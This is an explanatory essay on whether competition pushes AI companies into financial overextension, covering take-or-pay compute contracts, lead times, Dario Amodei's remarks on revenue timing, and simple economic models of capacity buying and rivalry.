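# Overextension in the AI build-out: uncertain timing, competition and the risk of a financial bust

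## What the claim says and what AI companies commit to

The AI build-out is the construction, since the early 2020s, of data centres full of specialised chips for training and running artificial intelligence. The companies behind it have to order chips, buildings and power well before they know how much customers will pay for the computing. Overextension means committing to payments that a firm can meet only if revenue arrives about as soon as it hopes. Some economists, and the head of at least one leading AI company, argue that competition pushes AI companies towards overextension. If revenue then arrives a year or two late, companies could miss payments and go bankrupt, and the boom could end in a bust, a sharp fall in investment and asset prices.

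The argument runs in five steps:

1. AI companies order capacity early. They sign for chips, buildings and power a year or more before the computing can serve anyone.
2. Nobody knows the date of the payoff. AI may well earn the money in the end, but the year in which it does so is uncertain.
3. Rivals make caution costly. A company that waits for certainty may have too little computing when demand comes, and lose its customers to one that did not wait.
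4. Little restrains the firms. Owners, managers and lenders could refuse to go along, but they have reasons of their own not to.
5. Late revenue meets fixed payments. The bills fall due on the dates in the contracts, and a company that cannot pay passes the shortfall on to whoever was counting on its money.

This chain could hold even if AI does not disappoint in the long run, but it depends on all five steps, and each could fail. A company that could get chips and power within weeks would have no reason to order ahead of demand. One that paid only for the computing it used would lose little if customers came late, and one with large profits from another business could wait for them.

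Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that misjudging by a couple of years when revenue will arrive can ruin a company that buys data centres to match its forecast. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, gives a fuller version of this argument. In its scenario, firms that expect only a few winners over-commit, returns disappoint, and a sudden loss of financing turns the boom into a long slump in investment. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) list an AI-driven fall in markets as one of three growing risks in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*.

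Opinion is divided, even within one institution. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate", but added that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. Several executives say spending too little is the greater danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, responded to talk of a bubble by saying "we see something very different", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

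### Capex, lead time, take-or-pay and default

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. If a company sells less than it expected, it can cut its electricity bill or its advertising, but it cannot get back what it spent on a building. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a single large campus for training AI costs roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware. According to the BIS, the five largest cloud companies together are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capex over 2025 and 2026.

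Lead time is the delay between committing to capacity and being able to use it. Amodei puts it at one or two years for a data centre. Permits and a connection to the electricity grid can take longer, several years in some places. Van Nieuwerburgh regards power as the main constraint on large training sites in many locations.

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Suppose an AI company signs for $10 million of computing a year for five years, but in the second year its customers need only half of that. The company still owes the full $10 million for that year and for each remaining year. The common alternative is pay-as-you-go, where a customer pays for each hour it uses a chip and can stop at any time. Take-or-pay moves the risk of weak demand from the seller of computing to the buyer, as long as the buyer can pay.

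A borrower defaults when it fails to make a payment on time or breaks some other term of its loan. The lender may then be able to seize whatever the borrower pledged, which in this industry can be a building or the chips. A company can lose money without defaulting. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, made a net loss each year from 2023 to 2025 but still grew quickly because lenders and shareholders kept supplying cash. Even a company with good prospects for the following year defaults if it doesn't have the cash when a payment is due.

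### The parties

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) sorts the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs. To see who might default, it helps to add lenders and to split the cloud providers into those with large profits from other business and those with none.

| Party | Examples | What it does | Where its income comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
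| Chip makers | Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC | Design or manufacture AI chips | Whoever buys the chips, mostly cloud companies |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Operate very large cloud data centres | Many kinds of customer, AI labs among them |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave | Borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out | A small number of large customers |
| AI labs | OpenAI, Anthropic | Train frontier models and sell their use | Businesses and individual subscribers |
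| Lenders | Banks, bond investors, private credit funds | Lend against buildings, chips and contracts | Interest from the borrowers |

Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies, without going through banks or the public bond market. The groups overlap. Google is a hyperscaler that also trains its own models, and many analysts count Meta as a hyperscaler although its data centres mainly serve its own applications.

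### From the chip order to the paying customer

The payments are easiest to follow for a single rack, a cabinet of 72 linked AI chips that draws about as much electricity as 75 to 100 American homes. Suppose a neocloud wants to rent out one more rack. The example is hypothetical, but its terms resemble those in real contracts.

The rack begins as an order to a chip maker. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them, so it must reserve supplies in advance. According to figures in GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, its commitments for supply and capacity in August 2026 were nearly three times its revenue for the quarter. The neocloud owes the price of the rack to Nvidia or to the firm that assembles it. The neocloud has little say over the timing. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes placing orders to suit lead times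 that the suppliers set.

The rack also needs a building and power. CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing data centre space. It expects to sign long-term power contracts for new sites before it has signed any customers for those sites.

The neocloud borrows to pay for the equipment. CoreWeave relies mainly on loans tied to particular assets and supported by its customers' take-or-pay contracts, so its lenders look to the customers' credit rather than its own. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) calls purchase commitments of this kind "quasi-credit". A customer's promise to buy raises the value of the neocloud, which lets it borrow more to pay for more capacity. Doubts about the promise lower that value, so the neocloud can borrow less and add less capacity. Lenders can protect themselves with strict terms, but competition to finance data centres is testing those protections, according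 to Asthana (2026) in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing*.

The AI lab that rents the rack owes the neocloud a fixed sum for years. CoreWeave's committed contracts last about five years on average, and they start either on a set date or when the capacity is ready. Where payment starts only at delivery, construction delays hurt the neocloud regardless of demand, because interest on the loan accrues while the rack earns nothing.

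The lab's own customers come last. Businesses that build software on the lab's models typically pay per million tokens (a token is roughly a word of text), while other customers take out monthly or annual subscriptions. Most of them can therefore cut back or leave long before the lab's five-year commitment ends. The lab is relying on many short commitments to meet a long one, and the neocloud's lender depends on both. In a December 2025 interview with Harvard Gazette, *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, Andy Wu of Harvard Business School said that suppliers have raised money to build data centres because OpenAI has promised to pay them later, and that if OpenAI's revenue grows too slowly, several of those suppliers will be in trouble as well.

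A hyperscaler often takes the neocloud's role in this example. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes their agreements with hyperscalers as a way of renting a stronger company's creditworthiness. The hyperscaler may own the data centre or be a tenant itself. One site can involve many commitments. For its Hyperion project, Meta sold 80 per cent of its stake to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint venture borrowed about nine-tenths of the project's value in October 2025. The venture owes the bondholders interest and repayment until 2049, but Meta owes the venture rent only from 2029, when the site should open. Meta has some freedom to stop using the site but much less to stop paying for it. It can leave at the end of any four-year lease, but the venture then puts the vacated part of the site up for sale, and Meta must make up the difference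 if the price falls short of a guaranteed minimum.

Chip makers can also guarantee the debt used to buy their chips. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp describes a June 2026 deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company that borrowed money, bought chips and leased them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which supplied them, covers any shortfall on the debt. The guarantee lowered the interest rate on the safest part of the loan. Hepp objects that Broadcom would probably have to pay just when weak demand for AI chips was hurting its own business. Suppliers also invest in or lend to customers that commit to buy from them, a practice known as circular financing.

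*AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a working paper in which Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su find that separate data centre projects can depend on the same few tenants, so one missed payment can reach several lenders. A lender that funds several data centres may therefore have spread its risk less than it supposes. The two economists also find that the existing debts are backed by substantial equity, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses before the lenders lose anything.

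### Four statements that are easy to confuse

People who call AI a bubble may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

They may mean that AI shares are overpriced, so that investors pay more for them than future profits will justify. If so, shareholders will lose money when prices fall. That alone does not stop a company from paying its debts, and Hepp points out that a data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its lenders while technology shares fall. Lower share prices do make it harder to raise new money, which matters a good deal to a company that cannot yet cover its costs from its own income.

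Or they may mean that the industry is overinvesting, that is, building more capacity than would maximise the combined return to society, whether or not any firm fails. A few very profitable companies could waste money on half-empty data centres for years without defaulting, because they could pay for them out of their own earnings.

Whether a firm is overextended depends on what it has promised to pay, how much cash it has, and when its income arrives, so one company can be overextended while another with identical chips is not. Hepp judges that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty. Wu considers the labs and neoclouds the most exposed because they depend entirely on AI growing along a particular path, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google would still have plenty of customers without it. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises concerns about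 young cloud companies that are taking on a lot of debt.

Overextension does not require overinvestment. Wu thinks the build-out is, if anything, too slow for the long run, especially in the electricity grid, but that companies can still fail if AI grows quickly but not as quickly as they hoped. Not every overextended firm fails. One whose revenue arrives on time will look prudent afterwards, even though it took the same risk as a firm that went bankrupt.

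The remaining possibility is that AI will not be useful. This would be a failure of the technology, and it would make the other three statements much more likely to be true. But if those three were true, it would not follow that AI is not useful. In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to fill it. The cable did become indispensable, as Hepp notes, but its first owners had promised more than they could pay in the meantime, and much of the financing behind them did not survive.

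## Buying computing capacity before demand is known

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he found it hard to see how AI could fail to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. He worried that the money would come later than the bills for the data centres. He had made much the same argument at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025.

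### The cone of uncertainty

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter's account of the DealBook interview, Amodei did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, a spread he calls the "cone of uncertainty". Because computing capacity has to be bought in advance, Anthropic already had to decide how much it would need in 2027. Buying too little would lose it customers to competitors, and buying too much could bankrupt it.

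Amodei gave Patel a larger example. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year. If tenfold growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. But if its revenue then came to "even $800 billion", Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue ran a year behind the forecast, the company would earn only $100 billion a year against a computing bill of $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would earn $250 billion. Amodei therefore buys enough computing for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve everyone.

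Amodei's test for a purchase is whether Anthropic could pay for it "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. He expects to do better than that scenario nine times out of ten. A company with higher profit margins can make larger purchases and still pass the test, since one that earns $2 for each dollar of computing can survive a larger revenue shortfall than one that earns $1.10. Amodei thinks Anthropic is safer than its competitors because it sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers. He accused some unnamed companies of "YOLOing" (from "you only live once"), and told Patel that they seemed not to have worked through the numbers in a spreadsheet.

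Amodei runs a competitor of the companies he was criticising, and he gave no figures for their exposure. His own test also has a weakness: nobody can observe a 10th percentile, and three years of tenfold growth give little idea of what a bad year would look like. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in November 2026, well above both figures Amodei had mentioned eleven months earlier. A forecast that can be this much too low may also be this much too high.

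### Patel's objections

Patel thought this caution fit poorly with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei has a hunch that within one to three years there will be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners and numerous enough to populate a country. Patel argued that such systems would be worth trillions, so a company that expects them should want the largest data centre it can get.

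Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue, which might follow one year later, or two, or conceivably five. An AI system might invent a cure quickly, but people would still have to test, approve and manufacture it. Even a programming tool that a start-up can adopt at once takes longer to adopt at a large company, where lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan how thousands of developers will use it.

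Patel then asked why the geniuses would need customers. If established companies hesitated to use them, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the lab could put them to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. This is his weakest reply, because a competitor's bankruptcy helps a cautious lab only if it happens before the competitor has taken the lab's customers.

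They also disagreed about the total. Patel said that even on Amodei's slower timeline, a lab should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei replied with an estimate for the whole industry. He said it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 (data centres are measured by the power they draw) and roughly tripling that figure each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. By that estimate, the industry was building roughly what Patel thought it should, though Patel pointed out that one could infer little about Anthropic from this. It also means that somebody will have to find several trillion dollars a year by the end of the decade, however careful any single lab is.

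Patel's last objection was that Amodei's purchases of computing capacity would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei said that was not his view. His purchases are consistent with that, because a company whose revenue grows very fast can be ruined by a delay of months. A buyer can be nearly certain that the revenue will arrive within four years and still be unable to afford the loss from guessing the wrong year.

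### How late revenue can be

The tolerable delay is how late revenue can arrive before it no longer covers committed costs. Suppose a company expects revenue of R a year on the day its payments begin, and the payments come to C a year. Its revenue grows by a factor of g each year, so g is 10 for tenfold growth. If revenue follows the planned path but runs D years late, then on that day the company has only R divided by g to the power D. It can pay if this is at least C. Solving for D gives the longest delay it can stand:

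tolerable delay in years = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of an AI lab, with invented numbers that fit the formula. The lab pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and half to train new models. So R is 150, C is 100, and the planned profit is $50 billion.

With these figures, the lab can tolerate a delay of about 2 months if revenue is growing tenfold a year, 4.4 months if threefold, and a year if 1.5-fold. Faster growth shortens the tolerable delay, even at the same profit margin, because each month of delay takes away a larger share of revenue. In the trillion-dollar example, R and C are equal. The logarithm of their ratio, 1, is zero, so the tolerable delay is also zero and any delay leaves the company unable to pay from its revenue.

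Lead time also matters, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If the same lab plans on tenfold annual growth and orders one year ahead, it can still pay as long as revenue grows at least 6.7-fold, but if it orders two years ahead, revenue has to grow at least 8.2-fold each year.

Cash reserves can keep a lab solvent while its revenue is less than its bill. The table extends the example by assuming that revenue keeps growing at the same rate after the delay, while the bill stays at $100 billion a year. It shows how much cash the lab would need to cover the gap until revenue catches up. The figures are illustrative.

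| Yearly growth in revenue | Tolerable delay with no cash | Cash needed for a one-year delay | Cash needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 months | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Threefold | 4.4 months | $18 billion | $87 billion |
| 1.5-fold | 12 months | None | $18 billion |

A lab with $50 billion in the bank could therefore survive a one-year delay at any of these growth rates, but it could survive a two-year delay only at the slowest rate.

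The same method shows that Amodei's remark about $800 billion is too strong if revenue is only late. At tenfold growth, revenue of $800 billion would reach $1 trillion in about five weeks, and the company would need only about $10 billion to cover the shortfall until then. But if revenue stayed at $800 billion, the company would fall short by $200 billion every year for five years. Covering a full year's delay at tenfold growth would take about $609 billion in cash, which no AI lab has.

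These calculations are optimistic in one respect, because they assume a constant bill, whereas labs sign new contracts every year. If the bill tripled each year along with planned revenue, a lab whose revenue ran a year behind plan would take in half of what it owed each year until it stopped adding capacity, and the growing shortfall would quickly exhaust any reserve.

Anthropic is better placed than the company in Amodei's example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its purchase and lease commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, though far larger sums fall due later.

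### How much to buy

To work out how much computing capacity a company should buy, economists and operations researchers use the newsvendor rule, because the tolerable delay only shows when a purchase becomes dangerous. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one, and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. A company buying computing capacity has the same problem, because it cannot store unused chip time to sell later.

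Say that a unit of computing costs c and earns r if a customer uses it. If nobody does, it is worth s. For every unit of demand that the company has to turn away, it loses a further p on top of the missed sale, perhaps because the customer leaves for good. Now suppose the company is thinking of buying one more unit. If demand turns out high enough to use it, the company gains r − c and avoids losing p. If demand falls short, the company loses c − s. It should keep buying until the chance of each outcome, multiplied by what is at stake, is the same on both sides. That happens when the probability that its capacity covers all demand equals

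(r − c + p) / (r − s + p)

In Amodei's simplified model, $50 billion of computing earns $150 billion from customers, so r is 3 and c is 1. Suppose unsold computing is worthless (s = 0) and turning customers away costs nothing beyond the missed sale (p = 0). The company should then buy enough to meet demand in two thirds of possible futures, and expect to have some computing left over in most of them. If turning away a unit of demand costs an extra 1, that share rises to three quarters. Competition tends to raise p, because customers who are turned away can go to a rival.

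A company with good margins should plan on having spare capacity, because a missed sale costs it twice as much as an idle unit. Half-empty data centres are therefore not in themselves a sign of recklessness. Companies that own the hardware may have even higher margins. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a rack of 72 chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. In October 2025 cloud companies were quoting between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. At those prices, a rack in constant use would pay for itself in about a year. But those were on-demand prices when customers were competing for chips, and customers on long contracts usually pay less.

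A lab that buys too little computing can also lose customers to competitors, Carpinelli and colleagues note, because it may have to send questions to weaker models, limit use at busy times or raise its prices. Claude became less reliable in early 2026 because demand had outgrown Anthropic's servers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A lab can sometimes fill the gap by renting computing at short notice, which is more expensive. Anthropic reported spending $5 billion on this in one quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of its filing in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Where such capacity is available, p is no more than the extra price.

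The newsvendor rule gives the purchase with the highest average profit, but it doesn't account for the possibility of bankruptcy. This omission matters in a hypothetical case where a lab's customers will want between 10 and 40 units of computing, with every amount in that range equally likely. Each unit costs $1 billion a year and brings in $3 billion in revenue if sold. With s and p at 0, the rule gives a purchase of 30 units. This looks safe, because in the 10th-percentile outcome the lab sells 13 units and takes in $39 billion, which covers the $30 billion bill.

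But the lab also has to train new models. If it buys another 30 units for research, following the half-and-half split in Amodei's model, its bill is $60 billion. There is then a one in three chance that demand will be below 20 units, too low for the lab to pay the bill from revenue. To pass Amodei's 10th-percentile test without drawing on reserves, it would have to cut the whole bill to $39 billion. The lab is overextended even though it bought only the most profitable amount for serving customers and an ordinary amount for research.

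### Why research does not pay the bill

A lab can use unsold computing for research, so s is above zero. If that computing is worth half of what it cost, the ratio in the newsvendor rule rises from two thirds to four fifths, and the lab in the hypothetical case would buy 34 units for its customers instead of 30.

Research is valuable, but its value doesn't come as cash the lab can use to pay its bills. In Amodei's model, the lab owes $100 billion and expects to use $50 billion of computing to serve customers. If customers want only $30 billion of computing, the lab has $70 billion for research instead of $50 billion and will probably train a better model. But its revenue is $90 billion, which is $10 billion less than it owes. To break even, it needs customers to use $33.3 billion of computing, two thirds of what it planned.

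A better model may bring in more customers next year, but the lab has to pay the cloud company this year. It can cover the shortfall only if investors are willing to fund it based on what its research might produce. They may be least willing just after the lab's sales have disappointed. Amodei made a related point to Patel, saying that a lab that spent everything on training would have no revenue and so could not raise money or sign computing deals.

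Research also brings diminishing returns. Amodei assumes that each further gain in a model's ability requires multiplying computing by the same factor. Raising spending from $50 billion to $70 billion is only a 1.4-fold increase, so he would expect the last $20 billion to add little. A lab that values its spare computing at the price it paid will therefore tend to buy too much.

### Waiting for better information

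A company that doesn't know what demand will be could wait to invest until it does. The standard account of why waiting can be worthwhile is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. If a company cannot undo an investment, investing today means giving up the chance to invest later, and that chance has value. A project should therefore be expected to earn enough to cover both its cost and the value of that chance, which rises with uncertainty about the future.

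*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that greater uncertainty went with less investment in a sample of American manufacturers. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) modelled a company that does not know whether its taxes will change. The company stops investing until the question is settled, then goes ahead with the projects it had put off.

AI companies describe demand as almost impossible to predict, yet they have been ordering more computing capacity. They may be reckless, or they may be responding to long construction times. "Investment Lags", a 1996 article by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange in the American Economic Review, shows that uncertainty can lead a company to invest sooner when a project takes a long time to complete. A company that waits for good news before building will miss the period when demand is at its best. A wider range of possible outcomes increases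 how much it could miss, but doesn't increase the potential losses from investing early by as much, because a company can abandon a project that turns out badly.

Another hypothetical example shows both effects. A company can buy capacity for $100 million. The capacity is equally likely to turn out to be worth a high or a low amount, and the average is $100 million. The two amounts are $130 million and $70 million in the less uncertain case, and $180 million and $20 million in the more uncertain case. If the company waits, it learns which of the two amounts the capacity will be worth.

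When capacity arrives immediately, the company pays the full $100 million when it orders. When capacity takes a year, the company pays $40 million when it orders and $60 million on delivery, and it can choose not to make the second payment. If it waits to order in this slower case, its capacity comes a year late and it loses half the value. The table shows the average profit from each choice, ignoring interest.

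| Delivery | Choice | Less uncertain | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Buy now | $0 | $0 |
| At once | Wait | $15 million | $40 million |
| After a year | Buy now | $0 | $20 million |
| After a year | Wait | $0 | $0 |

A company is better off waiting if capacity can be delivered immediately, and even more so as uncertainty grows. But when delivery is slow, greater uncertainty makes it worth buying now, because the company gains $80 million if demand is strong and loses only its first payment of $40 million if demand is weak.

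Later work suggests the result depends on how long the delay is. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty always discouraged investment when lead times were short. When lead times were long enough, some uncertainty encouraged investment but a great deal discouraged it, and the range of uncertainty that encouraged investment widened as lead times lengthened. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* describes an extreme case, with a long lead time and a discount rate of zero, in which a company should invest at the same time and on the same scale as if it knew the future.

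The AI build-out has the long lead times that the theory requires, but a take-or-pay contract removes the ability to walk away, which the theory also requires. If the company in the example owed the full $100 million whatever happened, it would gain $80 million in the good outcome and lose $80 million in the bad one. Buying early would be worth nothing on average, however uncertain demand was. Some AI contracts do let the buyer withdraw. Cape Fear Advisors counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, but that figure includes deals that depend on the supplier's own financing or permits, and deals that the supplier can end. A company can also escape its commitments through bankruptcy, at its lenders' expense. Long lead times are therefore a much stronger reason to order early under contracts that a company can cancel than under those it cannot.

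### Long contracts signed during a shortage

Computing has been scarce during the build-out, and scarcity makes contracts harder to cancel. In April 2026 analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capex that year, and even this was not enough to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The BIS warned that shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, though temporary, could worsen overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and are then more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

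A shortage lengthens lead times, so companies have to order further ahead, when they know less about demand. It also makes running out more harmful, since there may be no spare capacity to rent. Sellers can hold out for customers willing to commit for years, and their lenders want long commitments too. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, describes how investors lend against a lab's promise to pay. Anthropic's commitments, for example, include 20-year power deals, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

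A long contract also fixes a price. Suppose a lab agrees during a shortage to pay $100 million a year for five years. After two years new data centres open, and the same computing costs $60 million. The lab keeps paying $40 million a year too much until the contract ends, and a competitor that waited can undercut it. The tolerable delay doesn't capture this risk, because the lab can overpay even if its revenue arrives on time. Signing is still a sensible way to insure against a lasting shortage, because if the shortage gets worse, the lab has cheap computing that its competitors cannot get at any price.

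A lab could reduce the risk by asking its own customers to commit for longer. Anthropic has begun to do this, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that require a minimum spend. Much of its revenue still comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

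## How rivalry raises every firm's spending

Executives at the companies buying computing power have said that they would rather spend too much than too little. In July 2024, an analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcast Access in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He meant the risk that a company builds too slowly and then finds that superintelligence, AI smarter than humans, is possible within three years. He said this even though he thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, according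 to Molla's *Zuckerberg*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X in November 2025 that his company was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that too little would hurt it more.

Overbuilding would hurt OpenAI more than Google or Meta. Pichai said Google could use surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business, and Meta could draw on its advertising profits, but OpenAI has no comparable business to fall back on.

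In the terms of the newsvendor rule, all three men were saying that turning customers away is very expensive. That can be true for each company without being true for the industry as a whole. If Google has too little computing capacity and a customer leaves for OpenAI, Google loses the sale but the industry doesn't. Each company counts its own full loss when it decides how much to build, but not the loss it causes its rivals.

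In a hypothetical example, two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can spend either $10 billion or $30 billion. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally, and if one outspends the other, it gets 80 per cent. The table shows one company's profit.

| | Rival spends $10 billion | Rival spends $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $10 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
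| Company spends $30 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $10 billion more by spending heavily. The rival reasons the same way, so each spends $30 billion and earns $20 billion, half what each would have earned if both had held back. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls the large AI firms' position a "strategic trap" for this reason, though he does not think it irrational or bound to end in disaster.

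The trap depends on how much market share a company can win by outspending its rival. If that share were only 60 per cent instead of 80, each company would do better by spending $10 billion whatever the other did. The turning point in this example is 70 per cent. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thinks the AI market is well past any such point. In the Taipei Times (2025), he described the race to build the best AI as winner-take-all, with strong incentives to grow quickly even if revenue lags.

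### A contest for a fixed prize

More than two companies are competing, and each can choose any level of spending. Economists usually study such rivalries as contests, using a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to describe lobbying for government favours. In the model, each firm's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending, and losers get no refund.

Suppose the prize is worth V, one firm spends x, and all its rivals together spend Y. The firm's expected profit is

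V × x / (x + Y) − x

Spending one more dollar raises the firm's chance of winning, but by less and less as its spending grows. The firm should stop when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If there are n identical firms, they all choose the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

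spending per firm = V(n − 1) / n²

With five firms and a prize of $1,000 billion, each firm spends $160 billion and the sector spends $800 billion. Each has a one in five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so its expected profit is $40 billion. No firm can raise its expected profit by changing its spending if the others keep theirs the same. A firm that cut its spending to $80 billion would have a one in nine chance of winning and an expected profit of about $31 billion. Raising its spending to $240 billion would also reduce its expected profit, to about $33 billion.

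All five firms would gain if they cut back together. If each spent $80 billion, each would still have a one in five chance of winning, and its expected profit would triple to $120 billion. But each would then be tempted to spend more, because a firm that raised its spending to about $246 billion while the others stayed at $80 billion could expect to make $189 billion.

Adding firms lowers what each one spends, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but it raises the total. The table uses the same hypothetical prize. Its last column shows how late the prize could arrive before the sector as a whole made a loss, if money costs 10 per cent a year.

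| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Gain for the sector | Delay that wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion | 7.3 years |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $333 billion | 4.3 years |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion | 2.3 years |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $100 billion | 1.1 years |

### When the prize comes late

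Suppose the five firms each spend $160 billion, expecting the $1,000 billion prize on time, but it comes three years late. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $1,000 billion in three years is worth $751 billion today. The firms have spent $800 billion in total, so together they lose $49 billion. If they had borrowed all the money at 10 per cent, they would owe $1,065 billion by the time they received the $1,000 billion.

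If the firms know there is an even chance of a three-year delay, they expect the prize to be worth $876 billion on average and spend about $700 billion in total. Because they have allowed for the delay by spending less, the sector gains about $51 billion even if the prize is late, and about $300 billion if it is on time.

In this model, rivalry can therefore make the whole sector lose money only if the firms ignored the delay or thought it unlikely. In the five-firm example, the sector loses money in a three-year delay whenever the firms had put its probability below about one in four. They could have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky. Rivalry uses up most of the gain that would otherwise have offset the cost of the delay.

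Even if AI pays off in full and on time, individual firms can do much worse than the sector. If one firm wins the whole prize, it makes a profit of $840 billion, and each of the other four loses the $160 billion it spent. Any of those four that borrowed the money could default.

The same formula also describes a market that the firms split, with each firm's share of sales equal to its share of spending. Each of the five would then take in $200 billion and make a safe profit of $40 billion. The firms would spend the same amount in either case because their expected profit is the same, but four of them could go bankrupt if one firm won the whole market. The danger to lenders therefore depends heavily on whether AI turns out to have a single winner.

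### An estimate for AI

The simple contest can't show how much AI companies are overspending, because it assumes a fixed prize. Spending then only decides who wins, so the ideal amount is close to zero. Real data centres also serve customers, so an estimate of overspending has to separate spending that creates value from spending that only moves it from one company to another.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the BIS, models firms competing for a few dominant positions rather than for one prize. The firms decide how much to invest before they know how productive the technology will be, and they can commit early to gain a head start. They can fund their investment with debt and circular financing.

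Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which the paper calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times as much as the benefits to society would justify, so about a third of the spending would be excess. Where demand is less elastic, firms invest about three times the justified amount, and about two thirds would be excess.

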